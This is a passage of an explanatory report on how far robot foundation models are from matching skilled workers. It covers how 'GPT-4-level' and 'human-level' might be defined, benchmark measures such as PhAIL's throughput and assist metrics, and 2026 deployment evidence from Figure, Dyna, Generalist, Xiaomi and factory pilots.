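# How long from GPT-4-level robots to robots that work as well as skilled people

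## What would "GPT-4-level" and "human-level" mean for a robot?

A robot foundation model is a neural network that engineers first train on broad data (images, text, video, recordings of movement) and then adapt to control robots on many tasks. In an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described the goal as a general-purpose model that could in principle control any robot to perform any task. Most robots at work today are not general-purpose. Factories have had fast, dependable robots since the early 1960s, but those robots repeat programmed motions in workspaces that engineers have arranged around them. A foundation model has to handle places that haven't been set up for a robot, such as an ordinary kitchen.

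People who build AI models for robots tend to place them on the timeline of chatbots, saying that a robot is at GPT-3 or that the "ChatGPT moment" is two years off. If robots reach the stage that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached in 2023, how long will it be before they work as well as skilled people? Neither stage has an agreed test, and the answer can change by many years depending on how each is defined.

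### From instruction to movement

The best-known kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to produce actions. They hope the robot can then use what the model learned from the web, such as what a mug is or where milk goes.

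At each step the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joint positions. It returns an "action chunk", a short run of future commands. Researchers write the model as a policy π(A | o), a probability distribution over chunks A of H commands, given the observation o. They use a distribution because there are usually several good ways to pick up a cup, and the average of two good grasps may be a bad one. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then takes new pictures and repeats the cycle.

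However, many large models run only a few times a second, while a robot's joints need commands tens or hundreds of times a second. Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, splits the work between two networks. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second and summarizes them in a single list of numbers. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with new camera images and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. If another robot shifts position while handing over a bag of cookies, the small network can adjust the arm before the large one finishes its next update.

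This two-speed arrangement is one of three designs that Kadam and Parsa distinguish. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses a single network, which takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of commands, but each chunk supplies the robot with up to 50 commands a second. Other systems add a separate planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar design at Google DeepMind, in which a reasoning model works out the steps of a job lasting several minutes and a VLA makes the movements. Google's most recent general models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, can also control robot arms without a VLA, by writing and running code.

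Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, either to get work done or to record examples for the model to imitate. Figure used about 500 hours of such recordings for Helix, and Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours for π0. Developers want this training to transfer, so that the robot performs well in places, with objects or on tasks that were not in the data. New objects have proved easier than new tasks. Figure reports that Helix picked up thousands of household items absent from its training. *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 paper, reports that earlier VLAs could not solve new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their own training data until engineers tuned them for the specific task. The paper's own model did load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar task, with a person talking it through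 the steps.

### GPT-4 as a starting line

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its most striking property was breadth. With no further training, it could attempt a contract summary, a sonnet, a Python function or an explanation of a tax rule, often with usable results. In OpenAI's technical report, it scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and got 67% on a standard set of short programming problems. OpenAI also warned in the report that GPT-4 invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience. A lawyer could get a decent first draft of a clause from it, but no law firm could hand it a case, because somebody had to break the work into requests and check the output for mistakes.

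A fairly natural way to apply this to manual work is to define a GPT-4-level robot as one that can attempt most common manual tasks in unfamiliar places on instruction, but often fails and needs supervision. The definition includes unfamiliar places because GPT-4 could cope with documents it had never encountered. A robot that folds shirts superbly after special training on shirts does not qualify, but a clumsy one that will try any task in a stranger's kitchen might, even if it fails at many of them.

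"GPT-4-level" does not mean that the robot runs GPT-4. The blogger ameliakmichael notes that π0 and Helix use small, freely available vision-language models, and that once such a model can reliably identify what is on the table, better language understanding does not necessarily improve the robot's movement.

A robot could match GPT-4's breadth and unreliability and still be much less useful than GPT-4 was. GPT-4 wrote far faster than any person could, so a user might put up with poor drafts because they took only seconds. Robots are mostly slower than people, and one that takes three times as long as a worker and needs that worker to supervise it saves no time or labor.

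The comparison with GPT-4 is also strained because some physical mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone the way a bad paragraph can be deleted. In Patel's interview, Levine argued that physical errors are often easier to live with, because a badly folded T-shirt is easy to spot and the robot can try again, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. That seems right for laundry, but it is much less reassuring when the robot is handling hot oil or a frail patient, and Levine grants that some manipulation is safety-critical.

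### Other people's milestones

The most quoted milestone in robotics is the "ChatGPT moment" of Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree. His test for it has changed a lot. In August 2025, a humanoid had to follow its owner's instructions to smoothly hand a bottle of water to one person sitting in a large group, in an unfamiliar place (Liu and Qiao, 2025, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*). Three months later, it had to complete about 80% of tasks assigned by speech or text in an unfamiliar setting (Li, 2025, *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*). By April 2026, the test was 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments (CGTN, 2026, *Unitree Robotics founder*). A robot could pass that version by completing 80% of tasks in four-fifths of environments and none in the rest, for an overall success rate of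 64%.

Wang again gave the figure as simply 80% in a speech at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. He also admitted that Unitree's robots are less efficient than human workers and need retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*).

"80% of tasks" is ambiguous. Suppose a household has ten chores. One robot does eight of them faultlessly and cannot do the other two. Another can do all ten, but each attempt fails one time in five. Both score 80%, but the first robot's owner can hand over eight chores without checking the work, while the second's has to check everything. The second robot is much closer to GPT-4. Wang He, who founded the robotics company Galbot, uses a similar figure, 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without bespoke training, and The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are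 nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* raises the question of whether the agreement reflects engineering consensus or an industry talking point. Until somebody publishes a list of the tasks and a rule for scoring them, it is hard to rule out that the figure is a talking point.

Some people also take the phrase to mean a popular success like ChatGPT's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner", and a year later that the one for physical AI was "nearly here". An opinion column excerpted in OODA Loop's *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* replies that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and that if Huang meant adoption on that scale, the wait will be much longer. Popularity is a poor measure of a robot's ability, because a robot maker has to build a million robots to reach as many users as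 a website can add overnight. The price of motors could delay a popular success for years after the model was good enough.

The American company Generalist prefers a comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and has used it in two different senses. When it announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026, the comparison was commercial. GPT-2 had shown that scaling worked but had little practical use, while GPT-3 was good enough to sell for a few purposes, such as writing advertising copy. By Generalist's account, GEN-1 had reached GPT-3's stage by becoming reliable at some simple tasks after about an hour of robot data for each.

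Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* compared the model to GPT-3 for its ability to pick up a new task from one or a few examples. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and no further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and working zippers. That rate is too low for any factory, but Generalist says the result matters for its generality, not its success rate. The company therefore compared its robots to GPT-3 twice in a year, first for reliability on tasks they had trained for and then for breadth on tasks they had not. Neither ability implies the other, and a GPT-4-level robot needs much more breadth than GEN-1.5 showed.

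The length of a forecast also depends on which model it starts from. GPT-4 came out nearly three years after GPT-3, and ChatGPT came out between them, in November 2022. A forecast that starts at a "GPT-3 moment" for robots also has to include the time they take to get from there to GPT-4 level, where this report starts.

### Three finishing lines

"Human-level" is at least as ambiguous. Parada writes that Google DeepMind is still working on precision and speed to achieve "human-level dexterity", which covers only the use of hands, while an employer would care about the whole job. In this report, human-level performance means matching a *skilled* worker in quality, speed, reliability and the range of situations handled. It can apply to one task, one occupation or most physical work.

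Parity on one task is the easiest to reach. For example, a robot might fold boxes at a packing station as fast and as well as an experienced packer, including boxes that arrive creased or damp. Robots could reach parity on a well-chosen task at or before the GPT-4 stage, because developers can tune a model for one task while its general abilities are still poor. Conventional machines outpaced people at some repetitive factory work decades ago.

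Parity in one occupation means doing everything the job involves, including tasks that come up only twice a year. Full automation of the job means that no human steps in during normal work. Levine describes the change as one of scope, from making a coffee to running the coffee shop. In his household example, someone tells the robot something like "have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and check in with me about the shopping every Monday," and the robot does this for six months or a year. Folding a T-shirt is a tiny part of that work. The robot also has to notice when the detergent has run out and remember what it learned months earlier.

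This is much harder because an occupation is fully automated only when robots can do every task in it, so its date is the latest of the dates for its tasks. In an example with invented numbers, robots match hotel room attendants at vacuuming two years after the GPT-4 stage, at making beds after four, and at cleaning up after a sick guest after twelve. The average over tasks is six years, but the occupation takes twelve. Employers will surely redesign the job so that a person keeps the tasks robots can't yet do well, which may be very profitable but is not full automation.

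Parity across most physical work extends the same requirement to, say, the occupations that account for more than half of all paid manual hours. Patel suggested to Levine that a robot able to run a house on its own could also do most blue-collar work. This is plausible to a degree, since homes are cluttered and no two are alike, and a robot that copes with them has presumably learned something general. But Levine did not endorse the idea, and he declined to guess what share of physical labour robots could do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee lists work that no house contains: mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cable, and crawling under buildings to connect it. Robots could still reach parity across most physical work without ever matching a lineman, so parity in a single occupation may come later if that occupation is hard enough.

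Lee's list comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR. They discuss an endpoint further out than any of these, in which AI systems and their robots could maintain and expand themselves with no people left. Cotra calls it a late milestone and suggests forecasting weaker ones too. A standard of "most" tasks allows exceptions, but all of them would matter at this endpoint. Lee says that for many tasks a robot might do 99% of the work and still need a person for the other 1%, and if the task is at a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile. Lee also estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype, which is what all three finishing lines concern, to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable machines.

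## How is the gap between a robot and a skilled worker measured?

To match a skilled worker on even one task, a robot has to work as quickly and reliably as the worker for a whole shift. Robotics papers rarely test for that. They usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task, and often base it on a few attempts, with a person tidying up between them.

### The trouble with success rates

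*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers that tested VLAs on real robots, typically with 10 to 20 trials per task. None of the papers gave a confidence interval, the range within which the true success rate probably lies. A robot that succeeds in 7 out of 10 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Arkhangelskiy calculates that it takes about 380 trials to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, and at least 600 pairs of trials to show reliably that one model beats another by five points.

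More trials would solve that problem, but a success rate would still ignore speed. In *How do you know if you're making progress?*, Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, points out that a robot that picks up five items slowly and perfectly can get the same score as one that rushes through five and fumbles two. A success rate also ignores how well a robot recovers from mistakes. A robot that drops a spoon, finds it and tries again may be more useful than one that drops nothing in ten trials but freezes when it eventually drops something.

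In a typical trial, a person does part of the work by putting the objects back in sensible places between attempts. On a packing line, a robot starts each cycle from wherever the last one ended, perhaps with items wedged into corners or lying on top of each other. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the company Tommoro Robotics, reports that models with high success rates on single trials got worse rapidly when they had to repeat a task over and over.

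### Two bins and a robot arm

Positronic based PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, on a job that warehouses pay people to do. An operator puts items in one bin, and a robot arm has to move them one by one into another. The arm is a Franka Research 3, a common research model, with a two-finger gripper, a wrist camera and an over-the-shoulder camera. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The robot gets 30 seconds per item, about ten times as long as a person needs with bare hands.

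Arkhangelskiy tested four models that anyone can download: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, Hugging Face's SmolVLA, and ACT, which had no large-scale pretraining. None could do the job without further training, so Arkhangelskiy trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of teleoperation. In the blind trials, software chose the next model at random, and the operator, who did not know which one was running, could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. An operator who knew might give a favorite model an easier pile or more patience.

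The analysis measures the time T that the robot takes to place each item, counted from the previous successful placement. The time-to-success curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), gives the probability that the robot has placed an item within t seconds. The curve rises steeply if the robot is fast and ends near 100% if it is reliable. If the robot knocks a battery off the table, it can no longer place that item, so Arkhangelskiy sets T to infinity and the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out while the robot is still trying, the analysis records only that the item would have taken longer than the time already spent, much as medical trials treat patients who are still alive when the study ends.

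Human-relative throughput reduces two of these curves to a ratio. The average time per item is the area above the curve,

R = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = 240 seconds,

and the cutoff means that a lost item costs the robot 240 seconds. Human-relative throughput is the human's R divided by the robot's, averaged over the four kinds of object. For example, suppose a robot places half its items in 20 seconds each and loses the other half. Its R is 130 seconds. Against a human who takes 10 seconds and loses nothing, it scores about 8%, even though it is only twice as slow on the items it does place.

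The table's human-relative throughput figures come from Arkhangelskiy's May 2026 paper, and its other results come from Positronic's earlier launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*.

| | Units per hour | Items moved | Minutes between assists | Human-relative throughput (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% | – | – |
| Person teleoperating the arm | 330 | 100% | – | 100% |
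| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 | 13.8% (12.2–15.7) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 | 13.3% (12.0–15.2) |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 | 10.5% (9.2–13.2) |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 | 6.4% (5.7–7.5) |

### Five percent of which human?

In an April 2026 talk, *The VLA Reality Check*, Arkhangelskiy summarized the results as "5% of human throughput" and about four minutes between assists. The 5% compares the best model's 64 units an hour with the 1,331 a person picks with bare hands. The model reaches 19% of the pace of a person teleoperating the same arm. The May paper also compares the model with a teleoperator but gives 13.8%, at least partly because it penalizes lost items so heavily. Scored the same way, the best model would reach about 3.5% of a bare-handed picker's pace.

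The gap between the model and a teleoperator mostly reflects the model, because both use the same arm and gripper. A warehouse manager deciding whether to hire a picker needs the comparison with bare hands. In the launch results, bare hands were about 21 times as fast as the best model. They were about four times as fast as the teleoperated arm, which was about five times as fast as the model. A model that matched the teleoperator would therefore still leave this robot at about a quarter of a picker's speed.

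The figure of four minutes between assists is less reliable, because much of it may come from the time limit. A typical episode in the launch tests had eight items and a four-minute limit. Most episodes in the May paper ended because time ran out, while operators had to trigger a safety stop in only about 4% of π0.5's episodes. The paper defines mean time between assists as R divided by the share of items still unplaced at the time limit. With a 240-second limit, a robot that placed nothing would score 240/1 seconds, or four minutes. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the best model works productively for four minutes and then needs help.

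The ranking of the models is also uncertain. π0.5 and GR00T are too close to rank, even with 165 episodes each, and the order depends on the measure. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the highest human-relative throughput, and ACT was the most likely to place an item sooner than the teleoperator. ACT's successes tended to come early, but it also dropped the largest share of items outside the workspace. All the models fell furthest behind the human on their slowest items, so playing their movements back faster would probably not close the gap.

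The models were also sensitive to changes a person would hardly notice. When Positronic put the outside camera and the destination bin on opposite sides of the workspace, so that the other bin partly blocked the view, GR00T's completion rate fell from 58% to 36% and π0.5's fell from 51% to 45%. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist calls reliability and safety the biggest remaining bottleneck and worries about whether Physical Intelligence's impressive results would hold on a different table under different lighting.

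PhAIL probably understates what the best robots could do on this task in 2026. Arkhangelskiy used each model's default training recipe untuned, and Physical Intelligence had published the newer π0.7 before the paper came out. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, partly because they are expensive to run.

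### Speed against interruptions

Tommoro's Habilis-β paper proposes a simpler pair of measures. A robot repeats one task for a fixed time, usually an hour, and a person resets the scene only when the robot can't continue or takes too long. If the run lasts T seconds and the robot completes N tasks with K interventions, then

tasks per hour = N / (T / 3600)

mean time between interventions = T / K.

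Tommoro plots the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, so better robots appear further up and to the right.

In the real-world test, a humanoid took an item from each of two crowded bins, one with each hand, and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor. Habilis-β completed 124 cycles in an hour, with an average of 137 seconds between interventions. After ordinary training for the task, π0.5 completed 19 cycles, with 46 seconds between interventions. When Tommoro instead trained π0.5 on its own kind of data, which included long recordings of people repeating the task without a reset, those figures rose to 79 cycles and 95 seconds. Much of Habilis-β's lead therefore seems to come from the data. Tommoro ran the comparison itself. It did not time a human at the task, so the results don't measure how far either system is from a skilled worker.

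Even 137 seconds between interventions means about 26 interventions an hour. As in PhAIL, the number depends on the time limit for each cycle, because any cycle that overruns counts as an intervention. A robot with a longer limit would look more independent.

Tommoro's simulations show why output and the time between interventions need to be reported together. The engineers trained one version of the model to move faster when it was not handling anything delicate. Its output rose from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and its success rate hardly changed, going from 77% to 79%, but the time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds. At the same success rate, a robot that makes twice as many attempts in an hour will have about twice as many failures. The faster version therefore looks worse if judged only by the time between interventions, even though it needs no more help per finished task.

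### When does a robot save labor?

Whether the robot is worth having depends largely on how much human time goes into the work it finishes. Suppose it runs for M minutes, a person then spends a minutes helping it, and this cycle repeats. Let h be its human-relative throughput over the whole cycle, including the stop. In each cycle the robot does work that would have taken a person h(M + a) minutes, and it uses up a minutes of a person's time. It saves labor only if

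h(M + a) / a > 1.

Arkhangelskiy's April talk gave figures of h = 0.05 and M = 4. If each assist takes one minute, the result is 0.05 × 5 / 1 = 0.25, which is a net loss. A worker who spent that minute picking items by hand would finish four times as much as the robot does in the full five-minute cycle. One attendant could look after at most five of these robots, which together would do a quarter of one worker's job.

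The true result is probably a little worse, because PhAIL's throughput measures leave out the time the robot waits for help. If the robot produces nothing during the assist, the numerator is hM and the result falls to 0.20. The four-minute figure is also doubtful, for the reasons above, so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for judging any particular robot.

A robot that works at 5% of human speed and needs one-minute assists would have to run for 19 minutes between them to break even. At half of human speed, it would need to run for only one minute. With h and M as in the example, the robot would also break even if each assist took less than 13 seconds, which might be realistic if someone could free a stuck gripper remotely by pressing a button.

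A robot that works longer days needs proportionally more help. Epoch AI, which reviewed robots task by task, estimates that they are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and notes that a 20-hour working day can make up for that. The longer day can help get enough output from an expensive machine, but a robot that needs help every four minutes will need it throughout those 20 hours.

### A slower robot that keeps up

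A robot that runs with few interruptions can be useful even if it is slower than a person, as a Korean motor factory found. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a two-armed robot that the researchers' company, Neuromeka, installed on its own production line. The robot picks up a motor core, pushes three flexible cables into holes with less than a millimeter of clearance, and solders them in place. Skilled workers had always done this step by hand.

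The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Two of its 324 cable connections failed, and each took a person about 47 seconds to repair. The robot averaged 159 seconds per motor, while three experienced workers averaged 141 seconds. Kim and colleagues also projected output over an eight-hour shift in which people take a 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of work, to comply with Korean law. The breaks would raise the human average to 169 seconds per motor, and the robot would overtake the human after about an hour.

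That projection slightly overstates the robot's output. The 159 seconds excludes time when the robot slowed down or paused because a worker was reaching into its area. Dividing the full 5 hours and 10 minutes by 108 motors gives 172 seconds each. At that pace, the robot would make about 167 motors in eight hours, compared with about 170 for the human. Neuromeka also left three stoppages out of the running time, one for a jammed solder feeder and two because the operator had forgotten to load cables.

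The saving in labor is much clearer than the gain in speed. A worker had to visit the robot only every 12 to 15 minutes, to load parts and take away finished motors. If we assume each visit takes two minutes, the break-even formula gives about 6 for visits every 12 minutes. Kim and colleagues estimate that this stage of the line could produce 81% to 99% more, because the operator could run a neighboring machine and inspect motors while the robot soldered. They estimate a gain of only about 5% for the whole production process, since most of the time goes into other stages.

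Neuromeka got this reliability by giving up generality. Its robot follows a fixed program for most of the job and uses small learned controllers only for the awkward parts, such as guiding a bent cable into a hole. Each controller needed less than 20 minutes of training data, but the whole installation took over a year to develop. The engineers also trained π0.5 on a similar amount of data, and it was less reliable than their controllers at every step they tested. The factory result is good evidence that a robot can reach human pace on one carefully prepared task, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon a foundation model will do so on a task it has barely practiced.

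### What the measures leave out

None of these numbers measures how many different tasks a robot can do, so they can mislead, as the history of picking robots shows. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour, while a person doing a harder version of the task picked about 400. The winner of the next contest reached about 100, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). In *TossingBot* (2019), a robot that threw objects into boxes instead of placing them reached 514 an hour.

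The contests and TossingBot involved different objects and setups, so the speeds are only loosely comparable. TossingBot was about eight times as fast as π0.5 was on PhAIL seven years later, but it was unsuitable for eggs, as its developers acknowledged, and it couldn't fold a towel. π0.5 is much closer to a GPT-4-level robot because developers can adapt it to many kinds of work, which units per hour doesn't measure. Researchers who test language models can compare tasks of different lengths by their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes with a given probability. PhAIL doesn't allow that comparison because it has only one task, and its four kinds of object all appear in the training data.

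*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) gives a broader but rough measure of the gap. It assesses 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time and installation cost. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model did much of the scoring, with checks against expert judgments, and the count gives trivial and vital requirements equal weight. The result supports the point that a fast robot may still be unfit for a factory, but it can't show how many years away a fit one is.

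These tests also leave out learning time, because they start timing only after training has finished. PhAIL's models needed 13 hours of demonstrations to learn to move four kinds of object, and they still did it badly, while a new warehouse worker could start on the same job after a minute's explanation. A long setup hardly matters on a line that will make the same motor for five years, but in a small workshop whose jobs change every week, it could take more labor than the robot saves, even if the trained robot were as fast as a person.

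Judgment is even harder to measure. A dropped spoon and a dropped bottle of acid each count as one failure. When PhAIL's operators saw robots try to put one bin inside the other or push bins off the table, they recorded safety stops but did not measure how much damage the robots might have done. In the Korean factory, the robot could not detect that its cable holder was empty, which any solderer would have noticed at once. Neuromeka later added checks for eight kinds of fault. In stress tests, the checks caught 97% of missing or incorrect cables but only 78% of soldering failures, and the engineers still want a person to inspect the motors every 12 to 15 minutes for problems they did not foresee.

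## How capable are the best robots at the end of 2026?

Companies rarely put their best robots through a test as strict as PhAIL. Most of the evidence about those robots comes from the companies' own videos, press releases and factory reports, and hardly any two of these cover the same task under the same conditions. *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's February review (Rivière and Denain, 2026), goes through this evidence one task at a time, but robots have improved a lot at some of the tasks since then.

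### Fourteen tasks in February

Rivière and Denain picked five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks, such as delivering food. For each task, they looked for the robot that did it best, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone. They left out robots that follow a script or have a person at the controls, which excludes most robots now working in factories. They then weighed the evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and put each task in one of five categories.

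The lowest category, "early research stage", covers tasks that robots have done only in fragments. "Significant limits in lab" means that robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task counts as "validated in lab" once robots have shown most of the necessary skills in a controlled setting with reasonable reliability. "Pilot deployment" covers real work in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" covers commercial use with proven economic value. The table gives the ratings for seven of the tasks.

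| Task | Category, February 2026 | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production deployment | Close to human | Over 99% |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 4 times slower than a worker | Over 95% |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | About 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 27 seconds per rigid connector | 100% on four rigid connectors in the open; no attempt at the full task |
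| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | About 40% slower at the dishwasher | No figure; no robot has done the whole job |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | 2.5 times slower on a sandwich | Unclear |
| Assembling furniture | Early research stage | No figure | No figure; a person drove all the screws |

Some of these tests were much harder than others. A laundry robot could take ten times as long as a person and still pass, while a cooking robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Part of the gap between laundry and cooking in the table comes from this difference in difficulty.

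The rows also describe different robots. The arm that picks warehouse goods can't fold a towel, and the arms that fold towels can't unload a dishwasher. GPT-4 was a single model that could attempt either a contract or a sonnet. Listing the best robot for each task therefore makes the field look closer to GPT-4's breadth than any one robot is.

Warehouse picking is furthest along because a company can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, works in an area closed to people and signals for human help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, after an employee moves it into position.

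The figure of over 99% for picking comes from interviews with roboticists. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) report in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* that earlier picking arms often reached 99% without earning back their cost. An arm that makes 600 picks an hour at 99% fails six times an hour, and those early systems took about six minutes on average to restart after a failure that needed a person. At 99.99%, the same arm would fail about once in 17 hours.

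Foundation models may now be moving into this kind of work. In December, the trade site HumanoidMegaHub reported that Amazon had built a 62-billion-parameter robot model, about nine times the size of the larger of Helix's two networks, and was already running it on 500 robots.

### Sorting, folding and packing

Package sorting has changed the most since February. In May 2026, Figure live-streamed a ten-hour contest between its F.03 humanoid and an intern named Aime. Both had to find the barcode on each package and put the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. According to ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026), Aime sorted 12,924 packages, averaging 2.79 seconds each, and the robot sorted 12,732, averaging 2.83 seconds each. The robot reportedly took the lead around the fifth hour, when Aime went to the bathroom.

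A robot that had been four times slower than a worker was now within 2% of a person's speed. The comparison slightly favors the robot, because the person was an intern, not an experienced sorter, and the package count doesn't show how many landed the right way up. The job may also have been easier than the one in the review, where the robot had to handle several types of package and spread out plastic ones so a scanner could read them.

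Figure also tested endurance. It planned to have robots sort packages for eight hours but let them continue. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports 50,000 packages sorted after nearly 40 hours, with no reported failures. The run eventually reached 200 hours and about 250,000 packages, according to the website Live in the Future. That is one package every 2.9 seconds, close to a single robot's pace in the contest, so the robots probably took turns. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* says someone independent still needs to repeat the run and document it in more depth. Even so, this is probably the best evidence so far that a foundation model can approach human pace on one task for a whole shift.

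The best-known endurance run before Figure's was an internal test by the startup Dyna Robotics in 2025. For 24 hours, without human help, a pair of robot arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the arms folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model* (2025) gives the count as more than 700.

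The success rate implies about five failed folds in 850, which is impressive. The speed is harder to interpret. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person needs about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for a professional. Dyna may have timed only part of the cycle, or compared the robot with someone working slowly.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2 and compared it with DYNA-1, the model that folded the napkins. Both completed 99.9% of tasks, but DYNA-2's work met customers' quality standards 1.55 times as often. Even if all of DYNA-2's work passed, at most 65% of DYNA-1's did. In a separate trial at a customer's site, with no training there, 87% of DYNA-2's work was good enough, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. Rivière and Denain report that an earlier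 Dyna deployment folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients with 99% acceptance, so customers' standards and items evidently differ a lot.

Generalist's GEN-1 is a stronger case of one model learning several jobs. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, against 64% for its previous model, GEN-0. Those averages match its results for just three tasks: folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. The company acknowledges that success rates on some other tasks it tried were below 99%, and that some jobs would need a higher rate.

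Generalist's robots also handled 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 blocks in separate runs without intervention. A robot that succeeds about 97% of the time could plausibly complete a run of 86 without a failure, while a run of 1,800 puts the success rate above 99.8% with 95% confidence. Both calculations assume that Generalist did not select its best runs.

GEN-1 can fold a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. This time runs from when the robot touches the box to when it finishes folding, so it excludes fetching the box and putting it away. Generalist compares the time with other robots' times, not a human packer's, so the result is good evidence that robots are improving but weak evidence that they match skilled people.

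### On the factory floor

The Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi compares its humanoid robot with its workers. The robot loads self-tapping nuts at a station in a car factory, and over four months its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Xiaomi says this is one percentage point below its workers' rate, which means the robot fails twice as often as they do. On two newer tasks, sorting side panels for center consoles and folding up parts bins, it succeeds 90% of the time. These figures don't measure how fast the robot works.

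Figure's previous humanoid, Figure 02, spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed three at a time on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Fortune (2025) found that until March 2025 a Figure robot worked at the plant only during off-hours, despite publicity that suggested much more. By the end of the deployment, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, it ran ten-hour shifts on weekdays and had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

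Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, all three parts in place in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. It published the targets without saying how often the robot met them. The robot loaded 90,000 parts, or 30,000 cycles, in 1,250 hours. That averages roughly 150 seconds per cycle, nearly twice the target. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so it was probably faster while loading.

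BMW has since brought in the newer Figure 03 for a more varied job. The robot will pick unsorted parts out of containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*.

The best evidence on cables also comes from factories. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The robot in the Korean motor factory also handles flexible cables reliably. But both companies' robots do one job on one product, while Rivière and Denain's test requires a robot to reach into a cramped PC case and connect three types of cable so that the computer boots. No robot had attempted the test by February.

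### Dishes, toast and flat-pack furniture

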